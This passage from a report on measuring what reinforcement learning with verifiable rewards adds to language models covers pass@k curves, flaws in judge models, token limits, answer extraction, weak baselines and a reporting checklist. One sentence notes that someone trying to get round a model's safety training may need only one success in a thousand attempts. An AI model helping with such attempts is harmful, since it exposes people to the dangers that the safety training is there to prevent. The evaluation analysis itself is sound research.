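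They applied the measure to DAPO-Qwen-32B and its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, a pair that Yue and colleagues had also tested. On ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up with the tuned model and sometimes overtook it. On CoT-Pass@K, the tuned model led at every k up to 1,024 on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was especially wide on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended.

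The other three benchmarks gave less support. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, tuning made little difference because the base model already solved the problems with sound reasoning within a few attempts. On Minerva, the tuned model did not improve on the base model. Wen and colleagues think this is because Minerva has many physics problems and free-form answers, whereas DAPO was trained on math problems with whole-number answers. The clear result therefore comes from one pair of models and 60 exam problems.

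Their examples do show that luck can produce a right answer to a hard problem. In one problem, each corner of an octagon is coloured red or blue at random, and the task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a place that was red. For two, three and four blue corners, the base model counted 20, 40 and 46 colourings that work. The correct counts are 28, 56 and 22, but both sets add up to 106, so the model's final answer was right. The match may have been chance, or the model may have seen the answer to this 2024 problem in training.

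Wen and colleagues also give a reason why RLVR should improve reasoning even when the reward depends only on the answer. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts at a problem use sound reasoning, and sound attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time, while unsound ones do so 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.26. In a large GRPO group, sound attempts have an average advantage of about +1.5 and unsound ones about −0.4, so training makes sound reasoning more common. The same is true whenever sound attempts are right more often than unsound ones.

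This result is about the average attempt in a group that contains both right and wrong answers. It doesn't show that a model keeps its rare solutions, because most groups for a rarely solved problem contain no right answer. The number of problems the model solves with sound reasoning in at least one attempt could still shrink while the average quality of its reasoning improves.

Pass@1 also counts correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. When Wen and colleagues repeated DAPO's training, after 180 steps the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but the judge still found flaws in the reasoning behind a substantial share of the correct answers. The objection that large-k coverage counts flawed solutions therefore applies to gains in average accuracy too.

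### Whether a model can judge the reasoning

CoT-Pass@K is only as reliable as its judge. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's verdicts on hard problems by hand, and they present the reliance on a model as a main limitation. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested judges by planting errors in 720 correct solutions by two recent Qwen models, making four damaged copies of each. The table shows the share of solutions that each judge approved by majority vote, for the originals and for three of the four damaged versions.

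| Solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Wen and colleagues' judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number in the middle of the reasoning changed | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| The same wrong answer inserted throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the reasoning had no measurable effect on any judge. The two larger judges mostly reacted to a mismatch between the reasoning and the final answer, and were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it appeared consistently throughout. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning reduced approval by only 3 to 8 points. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a related failure in logical proofs, where model judges accepted a step that left out the rule it needed, but a formal verifier rejected it.

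The planted errors were small slips in otherwise good solutions, so a judge could miss them and still recognise an argument wrong from the start. The judges did treat older models' answers differently. Qwen3.6 approved 61.6% of the correct answers from Qwen2.5 models, the family that Wen and colleagues studied, but 94.8% of those from newer models.

A lenient judge can't by itself explain the tuned model's lead. If the judge approved everything, CoT-Pass@K would equal pass@k and the base model would catch up as before. Leniency also matters more as k grows. If a model reaches the right answer by bad reasoning 20 times and the judge has a 10% chance of wrongly approving each solution, the chance that it approves at least one is 88%. The lead must come from the judge rejecting the base model's solutions, so it is genuine only if those rejections were mostly right. A judge that wrongly rejected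 solutions for being short or untidy could produce the same result.

CoT-Pass@k adds little to pass@k for newer models. Taşaltı and colleagues found that pass@64 exceeded CoT-Pass@64 by an average of 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models but only 4.1 points for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. Either the newer models reason soundly when their answers are right, or their solutions look convincing enough to pass the judge's check even when the reasoning is flawed. The planted errors suggest that the judge's verdicts can't distinguish between these explanations.

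### How rare a success can be

Setting a minimum solve rate avoids the need for a judge. Cover@τ, the share of problems with a solve rate of at least τ, can show how quickly a model's coverage falls as τ rises. Dragoi and colleagues used it on OMEGA, a benchmark of generated mathematics problems with separate test sets for familiar and unfamiliar kinds of problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, with several RLVR algorithms.

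In one OMEGA task on probability, the familiar test problems had only 30 different answers. The starting checkpoint reached a pass@k of 1 after 8,192 attempts. Someone guessing at random from those 30 answers would have a 97% chance of being right at least once in 100 attempts on a given problem, so a perfect score after thousands of attempts is almost no evidence of knowledge of probability.

On unfamiliar problems of the same type, the starting checkpoint clearly beat the tuned models at large k. It also covered many problems when the solve rate required to count a problem as covered was below 1%, but its lead was gone when the required rate reached 2.5%. The lead came from problems that the starting checkpoint solved only a few times in a few hundred attempts. For comparison, choosing at random among 30 known answers would give a solve rate of 3.3%.

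Across five OMEGA tasks, the differences at higher thresholds were large. The table gives averages on unfamiliar problems, in percent.

| Model | pass@1 | Solved at least 20% of the time | Solved at least 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 8.3 | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 17.9 | 22.7 | 12.0 |
| GSPO, which weights whole answers instead of tokens | 18.0 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| KL-Cov, which limits the fall in entropy | 28.3 | 33.6 | 23.3 |

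The GRPO model solved about one problem in eight at least 80% of the time, whereas the starting checkpoint solved almost none that reliably. The choice of success-rate threshold can also change how training methods rank. GRPO beat GSPO at the 20% threshold but lost to it at 80%, although their pass@1 scores were almost equal.

But a minimum solve rate measures dependability and doesn't separate luck from skill. A model that finds a valid proof once in 200 attempts fails a 2.5% threshold, while a guesser with 30 options passes it. Whether the first model "can" solve the problem depends partly on what "can" means, and the answer matters less than the solve rate. On OMEGA, the starting checkpoint solved more problems at least once, while the tuned models had more problems that a user could expect them to get right.

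### Running out of tokens

A model that reaches its token limit before giving an answer gets no credit, however good its reasoning was. Extra attempts may not help if they all reach the limit too. When Taşaltı and colleagues raised the limit for two Qwen3.5 models on the 2026 AIME from 16,384 to 65,536 tokens, pass@64 rose from 40.0% to 96.7%. Most of the problems left unsolved after 64 attempts only needed longer answers.

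*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from this effect. The study compared 20 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the reasoning models they had started from. Each model attempted every physics and mathematics problem eight times at several token limits.

At a given limit, pass@1 is the share of attempts that finish multiplied by the share of finished attempts that are correct. Yang splits a change in pass@1 into three parts:

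- **Finishing** is the change in the share of attempts that finish, multiplied by the tuned model's accuracy on finished attempts.
- **Reliability** is the change in accuracy on finished attempts, multiplied by the share of attempts that the starting checkpoint finishes.
- **Reach** covers problems on which the starting checkpoint finishes all eight attempts and gets every one wrong. It adds up the tuned model's solve rates on these problems, subtracts the starting checkpoint's solve rates on problems where the tuned model finishes and fails all eight, and divides by the total number of problems.

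Suppose a starting checkpoint finishes half its attempts and gets 60% of those right, for a pass@1 of 30%. After training, it finishes 80% and gets 65% of those right, for a pass@1 of 52%. If reach is zero, finishing accounts for 19.5 points of the 22-point gain and reliability for 2.5. The model has mainly learned to finish its attempts in time, though a user might think it has become much better at reasoning.

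At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, whether models finished their answers accounted for 82% of the change in scores, measured so that losses didn't cancel out gains. The share was 92% on MATH-500 and 71% on physics. Yang then raised the starting checkpoints' limit to 64,000 tokens on problems where the tuned models had done better at 4,000. The checkpoints' average score rose from 44% to 80%, above the 68% that the tuned models had scored at 4,000. On problems where the tuned models had done better at 8,000 tokens, a higher limit closed most, but not all, of the gap.

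Reliability mattered more when the token limit was generous. In 16 of the 20 cases, the starting checkpoint finished at least 93% of its physics attempts at the limit used in training. At that limit, all 16 tuned models were more reliable than their starting checkpoints, by an average of 3.2 points, while finishing more attempts added only 0.2 points. Some of the reliability gain may reflect how answers were presented, because in 12 of 40 problems that Yang examined closely, the tuned model's advantage came from the form of the answer or from grading.

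Reach never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the tuned model had solved. After more sampling and a closer reading, only five still counted as real gains. The starting checkpoint solved most of the others when it had more attempts.

This supports the view that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more dependable. But "cannot solve" here means that all eight finished attempts were wrong, which is the most likely result even for a model that solves the problem 5% of the time. Subtracting the reverse cases cancels much of this noise, but a reach near zero can then hide gains and losses of similar size. Eight attempts are also too few to test for a reversal at several hundred attempts.

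Requiring all eight attempts to finish also leaves out some possible new abilities. On some problems, the starting checkpoint never gave a right answer but ran out of tokens at least once. These problems accounted for about a tenth of the gain where the checkpoint usually finished within the token limit, and about a third where it often didn't. Even with 64,000 tokens, the checkpoints solved fewer than half of those the tuned models got right. Counting these problems as unsolved would raise the reach of ProRL's second version to 6.7 points, but no other model's would exceed about 2.

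Yang recommends comparing a tuned model with its starting checkpoint at or above the token limit used in training, and reporting the share of finished attempts alongside pass@1. Testing below the training limit makes a model that learned to write long answers look worse than it is. Three of the 20 models scored below their starting checkpoints on physics at 16,000 tokens but not at their own training limits. Yue and colleagues followed the token-limit recommendation in their own training runs, allowing 8,192 tokens per answer in training and 16,384 in testing.

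### Which models the evidence covers

Most studies of RLVR use models with at most 32 billion parameters, as Wen and colleagues note, because reinforcement learning is expensive. The companies behind the strongest systems of 2026 have not published the base models, so outsiders can't compare pass@k curves from before and after training. All 20 of Yang's pairs started from models that had already learned to write long chains of thought, usually from a stronger teacher, so the pairs show only what a later round of training added.

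The limit may also depend on the training methods tested. Yue and colleagues suggest that a language model has so many possible outputs that it can only explore near what pretraining made likely, and anything further away is usually nonsense that earns no reward. They contrast this with systems that learned Go or Atari from scratch and kept improving. If they are right, better exploration or tasks with feedback over many steps might remove the limit.

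*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* describes a variant of reinforcement learning that only penalizes wrong answers. In two small Qwen models, this training raised pass@k above the base model's at every k up to 256. This result is enough to refute the claim that reinforcement learning must narrow coverage, though it doesn't show that the usual methods avoid narrowing it.

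### When coverage is useful

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, advises developers to report pass@1 for claims about deployment and pass@k for claims about capability. It also warns them against switching between the two to make a result look better.

When a reliable checker can pick out the correct attempt, the user needs only one success, and the solve rate determines how many attempts that takes on average. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time needs 100 attempts on average, while one that solves it 25% of the time needs four. A tuned model therefore usually needs fewer attempts, except on problems it can no longer solve.

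Someone with access to both models can split the attempts between them. In the earlier example, the base model solved each of ten problems 10% of the time, while the tuned model solved six of them 90% of the time and never solved the other four. With 16 attempts per problem, the base model's coverage is 81% and the tuned model's is 60%. Giving two of those attempts to the tuned model and 14 to the base model would raise coverage to 91%.

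A checker that makes even a few mistakes can cancel this advantage. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the model's solve rate is 50%, 99% of the accepted answers are correct, but at a solve rate of 0.1%, only 9% are. To find rare successes reliably, the checker must accept wrong answers at a rate well below the model's solve rate.

Coverage can also matter when choosing a model for further training. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) uses pass@k as a measure of potential, because reinforcement learning can only reward a correct solution that the model produces. But pass@256 may include many problems that the model almost never solves in the eight attempts of an ordinary training group, and the model would learn little from those problems. Pass@k at the number of attempts used in training gives a better idea of how often the model will produce a correct solution to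 learn from.

Someone who asks a medical or legal question once, and has no way to check the answer, needs a model with a high pass@1. Rare successes matter much more when a single one does harm. Someone trying to get round a model's safety training can make a thousand attempts and may need only one to work, so the model's average behaviour is a poor guide to that risk.

Two models with the same pass@1 can differ in consistency, which matters for work that has to succeed every time. If a model handles every type of request correctly 90% of the time, it has only a 43% chance of getting the same request right eight times in a row. A model that always handles nine types out of ten and always fails the tenth gets 90% of the types right all eight times. The first model has better coverage, but the second is easier to deploy because its owner can learn which requests to send elsewhere.

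## What an untuned baseline adds and how to measure it fairly

Users can tell from a tuned model's score how well it is likely to perform, but they need the base model's score to tell how much of that performance came from tuning rather than pretraining. Testing the base model with a better prompt or a few more attempts shows whether either would have raised the score as much as tuning did, with far less compute. Comparing the two models' results can also reveal problems that the base model solved but the tuned model no longer does.

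### Three baselines and the question each answers

Papers use three different models as the "before" in a before-and-after comparison.

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Pretrained base model | How much did all the post-training add? |
| Starting checkpoint | How much did this round of tuning add? |
| Instruct model of the same size | Is the new model better than one people can already use? |

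The choice of baseline can change the size of a gain severalfold. In the standardized tests of *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, averaged 37.0% on AIME 2024 over ten runs. Its starting checkpoint, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, scored 28.7%, so the gain was 8.3 points. The gain was 25.7 points over the pretrained model underneath, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which scored 11.3%, and 25.0 points over Alibaba's instruct version of that model, which scored 12.0%. About two-thirds of the gain over the pretrained model came from distillation, before DeepScaleR's developers began their work. This split is rough because the Qwen2.5-Math models had a limit of 4,096 tokens and the others had 32,768.

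When reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, the first two baselines are the same, but the third can still lead to the opposite conclusion. In the same tests, Oat-Zero-7B scored 79.4% on MATH-500, 15.1 points above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but 3.5 points below Alibaba's instruct version. Reinforcement learning improved the base model, but someone choosing a model for such problems would do slightly better with the instruct version. The comparison doesn't show which training method is better, because the two recipes also used different data.

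### How a weak baseline creates a gain

When poor testing lowers a baseline's score, the apparent gain from tuning grows by the same amount. In a May 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models with Alibaba's official figures or with those of *A Sober Look*, which Prabhu co-wrote. Most of the papers had reported much lower starting scores. In several cases, the tuned model's reported score was below the score that Alibaba or *A Sober Look* gave for the model before tuning.

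Chandak and colleagues suspected ordinary faults in the tests, such as the wrong answer format, a program that missed valid answers, an unsuitable temperature, a short token limit or missing worked examples. An evaluator can fix all of these without training the model.

In *Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using random rewards. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards depended on correct answers. They measured a starting score of about 49%, whereas *A Sober Look* measured 64.3% for the same model and benchmark. Two other research groups had also measured about 64%.

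| Training | Approximate final score | Gain from 49% | Gain from 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | 70.4% | 21.4 points | 6.1 points |
| Correct rewards | 78.1% | 29.1 points | 13.8 points |

The last column subtracts a score measured in one set-up from a score measured in another. A reader of the essay objected that a better test set-up might add 15 points to the tuned model as well, leaving the gain unchanged. Running both models in the same set-up would test this. Chandak and colleagues agreed that this would be ideal, but they knew of no released weights for the tuned models. They replied that their main point was that if changing the test settings can raise accuracy, a similar rise after reinforcement learning is poor evidence of better reasoning. Both sides agreed that the papers gave too little evidence for their claims, which is weaker than saying that the gains were false.

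Other scores in *A Sober Look* suggest that a better set-up would not have raised both models' scores equally. Three models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards scored between 76.5% and 79.4% in its tests, close to the 78.1% that Shao and colleagues obtained in their own set-up. If the standardized tests added 15 points to every model, Shao and colleagues' model would score about 93%, far above the other three. The untuned model probably gets most of the extra points, which would put the true gains nearer to those in the last column. This evidence is indirect because the training runs differed.

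Shao and colleagues also found that training with random rewards raised the share of answers in which the model reasoned by writing code, without running it, from 65% to more than 90%, which helps explain the gain. They attribute this change to a bias in GRPO's clipping, which limits how much each update can change the model. The bias can amplify a model's existing tendencies even when the reward contains no information. The cause is still disputed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists two rival explanations, one of which is that the model had seen the test problems during pretraining.

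A prompt can bring out the same habit. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the paper, the Spurious Rewards team reports that adding the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." raised the untuned 7B model's score by 15.0 points. The team also found that using meaningless placeholder text as a prompt raised the score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, almost as much as training with random rewards had. The team says its training results hold across several prompts, so a poor prompt may not account for all of the gain from training. But without the untuned model's scores under these prompts, a reader could not know how much of that gain a change of prompt alone could produce.

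A worked example can do even more. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), another of the seven papers, put its training example into the prompt of the untuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, along with a model-generated solution. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 51.0% to 75.4%, and the average over six benchmarks rose from 22.4% to 37.4%. Training on the same example still gave better results than the best prompt, which makes this a useful comparison because it shows that training adds something beyond prompting.

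Random rewards are also useful as a control. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards added 7.7 points more than random ones. That difference doesn't depend on the starting score, so it is a better estimate of what the information in the reward contributed. The control is informative only for the model and prompts tested. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo2 models, but *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that the effect on OLMo-2 depended on the starting checkpoint and the prompt. When the "questions" were strings of random tokens, the results of random-reward training differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a math problem.

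### Correct answers in the wrong place

Before a checker can grade an answer, a program called an extractor has to find it in the model's text. Many extractors look first, or only, inside a \boxed{} command, the usual way to mark a final answer in mathematical typesetting. A model that writes "The correct answer is B" may therefore get no credit.

In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much of an apparent gain can come from answer format. Lyu collected answers from base models and their RLVR-trained versions to multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, then scored the same text twice, first with extractors copied from public code and then with one that accepted any clearly stated answer, boxed or not. On 500 science questions, one 7B model gained 30.6 points under a box-only extractor but only 9.8 under the second extractor. The other 20.8 points came from the tuned model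 writing its answers in the box.

Across 46 such comparisons with four pairs of 7B models, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of the gain came from a change of format. The estimate was 77% when language models read a sample of the answers without being told which model wrote each one. The share was still 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer, because the tuned models followed that request more often.

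Lyu's result doesn't apply to every gain. In a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe, format explained about 2% of the gain, because the base model already boxed its answers when asked. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both the base and the tuned 7B models boxed nearly all the answers that Lyu's extractor could read, and the format gain was close to zero. Lyu chose the prompts and applied some extractors to benchmarks their developers don't use them for, so the 82% is not an estimate of the error in any published score.

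Missed answers can lower a model's pass@k much more at small k than at large k. Suppose a base model and a tuned model both solve every problem half the time, but the extractor reads only a quarter of the base model's answers. The base model's measured solve rate is then 12.5%, so it appears to trail by 37.5 points at one attempt. At 32 attempts it trails by only 1.4 points, because one correct answer that the extractor reads is enough. The curves would seem to show that tuning had made the model more reliable without helping it solve more problems, even though the two models were equally good. This error can exaggerate the tuned model's lead at k = 1, but it can't create a lead for the base model at large k.

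The tuned model can also lose points if the test asks for a different answer format from the one used in training. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to box its answers to school word problems, then asked for the answer after hash marks instead. Before training, 95.45% of responses contained the answer in the requested format. That share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five training runs and rose slightly in the fifth. A test that accepts answers only in the requested format would understate these models' mathematical ability, although they would still have failed to follow the instruction.

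### Which gains survived standardized tests

*A Sober Look* first measured how much the same model's score can vary. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p by up to 8. Scores on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, even after averaging over several seeds. Two popular evaluation programs gave one model identical scores but differed by 4.5 points on another. Leaving out the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, lowered the scores of instruction-tuned models.

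The researchers then tested published models under common conditions, choosing the best sampling settings for each. They used ten seeds for the small contests and three for the larger benchmarks. Most models trained by reinforcement learning from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B showed no significant improvement over it. DeepScaleR was the only one with clear gains across benchmarks. Two others, II-Thought and FastCuRL, improved modestly on AIME 2024 but not significantly on the 2025 exam.

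Gains over pretrained models held up better. Three models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, including Oat-Zero, beat it by 12 to 15 points on MATH-500 and by 10 to 15 points on OlympiadBench. But on AIME 2025 they scored 7.8% to 10.7%, compared with 8.7% for the base model. Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, beat Alibaba's instruct model of the same size on five of six benchmarks.

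The study also compared models at five and ten attempts and reported no consistent loss of diversity after reinforcement learning. Some of its results suggest a reversal, though. II-Thought led its starting checkpoint by 2.5 points at one attempt on AIME 2024 but trailed by 3.6 at ten. DeepScaleR went from 6.1 points ahead to 1.7 behind on AMC 2023. These exams are short, so deficits this small may be due to chance. The study did not test beyond ten attempts.

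Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, ran a second set of standardized tests, averaging 32 runs per problem. The table shows AIME 2024 scores for three models included in both studies, all trained from the same distilled checkpoint.

| Model | Developers' score | *A Sober Look*, 10 runs | Tu and colleagues, 32 runs |
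|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | 30.9% |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 34.7% | 31.5% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 38.5% |

The starting checkpoint scored 28.7% in *A Sober Look*, so Open-RS3's gain shrinks from 18 points to one or two. Two independent tests agreed closely, so it is unlikely that either underestimated this model's performance.

When Tu and colleagues tried to reproduce 14 published scores, eight came out lower and six higher. For one Nvidia model, the reproduced score was 8.7 points lower on Minerva but 6.4 points higher on AMC 2023. These comparisons show that scores depend on the set-up, but they cover only the tuned models, so they do not directly measure how much each gain would change.

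Some of the confusion comes from similar names. A score labelled avg@64 is the average accuracy over 64 runs, so it estimates pass@1 and is not comparable to pass@64.

### Models that answer more questions

A tuned model can also score higher because it no longer declines to answer. Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 factual questions and gets 100 right. After tuning, it answers all 1,000. It still gets 100 of the original 500 right and guesses 50 of the others correctly. Its accuracy has risen from 10% to 15%, but its wrong answers have more than doubled, from 400 to 850.

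Tu and colleagues looked for this pattern by counting unanswered questions and measuring accuracy on the questions that every model in a group attempted.

| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% |
| Distilled 14B model | 102 | 10.5% |
| 14B model trained by reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% |
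| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% |

The tuned 14B models answered far more questions but were no more accurate on the shared ones. They were also worse calibrated (their confidence matched their accuracy less well). The distilled model changed as much as the one trained by reinforcement learning, so the effect isn't specific to RLVR. DeepSeek-R1 answered more questions than DeepSeek-V3, and it was also more accurate on the shared ones and better calibrated. Plain accuracy would not distinguish DeepSeek-R1's improvement from the 14B models' increase in questions answered.

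### Which prompt the base model should get

Yue and colleagues gave the base and tuned models the same prompt, so any difference in the results comes from the models' weights. But the tuned model has usually been trained on that prompt thousands of times, while the base model's training data may contain nothing like it. In an extreme case, *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) found that a small Qwen3 base model produced gibberish when the prompt used the chat template. We could infer almost nothing about the model's abilities from a near-zero score under those conditions.

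The alternative is to give each model the prompt that suits it best. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), a study of how well language models imitate answers to opinion surveys, did this for Qwen3 models. The base models completed a text ending in "My choice is Letter:", while the post-trained models were told to act as a survey participant. The researchers chose the prompts that made a valid answer most likely, without looking at how closely the answers matched those of real people, so their choice could not favour either kind of model on that measure.

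Both models should get the same number of candidate prompts, and the evaluator should choose each model's prompt using problems that are not in the final test. Otherwise, the search for a good prompt can itself create a gain. Trying 50 prompts on one model and only one on the other makes the comparison unfair, whichever model gets the 50. The success of meaningless placeholder text shows how unpredictable the best prompt can be.

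Worked examples in the prompt raise the same question. Chandak and colleagues concede that it isn't entirely fair to compare a tuned model without examples to a base model with them. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat prompting with examples, which requires no training. That is a reasonable minimum for a claim about reasoning, but the tuned model should be tested with the examples too.

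It is best to compare the models both with a shared prompt and with the best prompt for each, because the two comparisons answer different questions. Suppose a base model scores 40% with the tuned model's prompt and 60% with its own best prompt, while the tuned model scores 75% with the first prompt and no better with any other. The gain is 35 points with the shared prompt and 15 with the best prompt for each model. Someone who can't change the prompt in an existing product would care about the first figure. The second is a better measure of what tuning added beyond what a good prompt could bring out, because it excludes the 20 points the base model gains from a better prompt alone.

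### Sampling settings and unequal attempts

Temperature raises a similar problem, because the best temperature for a single attempt is usually too low for a hundred. *A Sober Look* recommends choosing the best temperature and top-p for each model and keeping them fixed across tasks, but one setting may not be enough for a whole pass@k curve. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that a higher temperature or a larger top-p improved a tuned model's pass@k at large k, partly offsetting the loss of variety from reinforcement learning. An evaluator can draw each model's curve at several temperatures and compare the models' best scores at each k, as long as both models are tested at the same settings.

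Choosing the best setting on the test itself inflates the score. If ten settings are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the highest of the ten will be about 4.6 points too high on average. Tuning the temperature on a separate set of problems avoids this.

Unequal numbers of attempts can distort a comparison even more. Tu and colleagues describe a recurring practice of comparing a tuned model's pass@k with a base model's score from far fewer attempts. In the earlier ten-problem example, the tuned model led by 3 points when both models had eight attempts. If the base model had only one attempt, the lead would grow to 50 points, almost all of it due to the tuned model's extra attempts.

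Both models also need the same token limit, and Yang's rule is to set it no lower than the one used in training. Even then, the same number of attempts can use different amounts of computation, because a reasoning model may write ten times as much per attempt as its base model. Reporting the average number of tokens per answer lets readers compare the computation themselves.

### The minimum standard and a checklist

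Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for claims about RLVR, with three parts:

1. Evaluators give both models the same sampling budget and plot accuracy against k, with at least three seeds and a measure of uncertainty.
2. They report how often each model declines to answer, its accuracy on shared questions and its calibration. If a language model judges the answers, they also test how far the scores move when its instructions change.
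3. They check whether the model has memorized the benchmark, and include at least one test set that shows no sign of this.

The first part would expose most of the reversals described so far, if k goes high enough. But three seeds are too few for a small exam such as AIME, for which *A Sober Look* recommends at least ten. Tu and colleagues also suggest summarizing the curve by the area under it, but this can hide a crossover. In the ten-problem example, averaging pass@k over every k from 1 to 32 gives 0.73 for the base model and 0.60 for the tuned model. Averaging over only 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which roughly corresponds to the area on a logarithmic scale, gives 0.50 for the base model and 0.59 for the tuned model. The ranking depends on the scale of the horizontal axis, so the area can't replace the curve.

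The standard also leaves open which baseline to use and which prompt to give it. A short checklist that covers these points would ask developers to:

- name the exact starting checkpoint, and test the pretrained base model and an instruct model of the same size as well, where they exist
- publish the full pass@k curve for each model, from k = 1 to the largest k they can afford, with the number of samples per problem and error bars
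- list the problems gained and lost, with the number of correct attempts by each model
- print the prompts, chat templates and worked examples, and give results for both a shared prompt and each model's best one
- use the same extractor and checker for every model, and report how often the extractor finds an answer
- state the temperature, top-p and token limit, how they chose them, and the share of attempts that finished
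- count refusals and blank answers separately from wrong ones
- release every sampled answer, and the model weights if possible.

The last item makes it possible to correct mistakes in the others. Lyu could separate changes in format from changes in accuracy by rescoring stored answers, without more training. The dispute over *Spurious Rewards* would have been easy to settle if Chandak and colleagues had been able to do the same.

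### Which base models outsiders can test

Developers release some base models and withhold others, even within one model family. Alibaba withheld the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model but published the ones with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, so outsiders can measure the full effect of post-training only on the smaller models.

The most useful releases for studying RLVR are pairs in which reinforcement learning is the only difference between a public base model and its tuned version. Lyu considered 22 candidate pairs, and ten qualified. Many popular reasoning models start from a model that had already been tuned. *A Sober Look* lists ten models trained by reinforcement learning in its survey of evaluation settings, and seven of them began from the same distilled checkpoint. Their developers can easily compare them with that checkpoint, but this comparison doesn't measure the effect of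 distillation. Outsiders can still measure that effect in this case because the pretrained Qwen model is public.

Published reports also leave out details needed to judge a baseline. Lyu surveyed 18 recent releases of reasoning models and found 17 multiple-choice results outside the models' training domain. Developers extracted 13 of these from generated text, where differences in format can affect the score, and did not explain how they obtained another three.

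A company that keeps its base model private could still publish pass@k curves for it, though readers would have to trust its choice of prompts and settings. Independent evaluators with access to the model could check those choices.

Some public base models, such as Olmo 3 Base, have already been trained on instruction data. Comparing a tuned model with such a base still measures what the later stages added, but it counts the effects of the earlier instruction data as part of pretraining. Two developers could use the same data, one in midtraining and the other in fine-tuning, and end up with equally good models but report very different gains from post-training. Gains over a base model are therefore comparable between model families only if the developers disclose what each base model was trained on.

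## Why one domain is not enough

A base model's pretraining data also affects which benchmarks can show a gain. Tuning can add little coverage on contest mathematics that the model already handles well. But the model's coverage on an unfamiliar kind of puzzle may start near zero, in which case tuning can hardly lower it.

Guessable answers can also change the result, which may partly explain why, at 128 attempts, AceReason-Nemotron 1.1 kept its lead on code but almost none of it on AIME. Multiple-choice tests are the extreme case, since a model that picks at random among four options has a 99% chance of choosing the right one at least once in 16 attempts.

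The effect of tuning also depends on how close the test domain is to the tuning data. Training on contest mathematics should help most on more contest mathematics. In other domains it has side effects, some useful, such as finishing within the token limit, and some harmful, such as boxing an answer when the user asked for another format. The source of a gain also varies by domain. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, finishing within the token limit explained more of the score changes on MATH-500 than on physics.

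### Contest mathematics and logic puzzles

In June 2025, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* compared base and tuned models in more than one domain. The researchers built GURU, a training set of about 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, tables and simulation (working out a program's inputs or outputs without running it), and used it to train the 7B and 32B Qwen2.5 base models with GRPO. They then plotted pass@k on AIME 2024 and on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver fills in a grid from a list of clues.

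| Model size | AIME 2024 | Zebra puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | The curves cross at k = 64 | The tuned model widens coverage, then levels off near k = 32 |
| 32B | The tuned model leads at every k tested | The tuned model widens coverage and is still rising at the largest k |

Testing only the 7B model on AIME would have shown a reversal, while testing only Zebra puzzles would have suggested that reinforcement learning widens coverage.

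The researchers suggest that Qwen's pretraining included far fewer Zebra puzzles than contest problems, though they didn't measure this. A separate experiment gives the idea some support, although it measured accuracy rather than coverage. They trained each base model on 3,000 problems from a single domain and tested it on all six. Mathematics, code and science scores rose even when the training problems came from another domain, whereas logic, simulation and table scores improved mainly with training on problems from the same domain.

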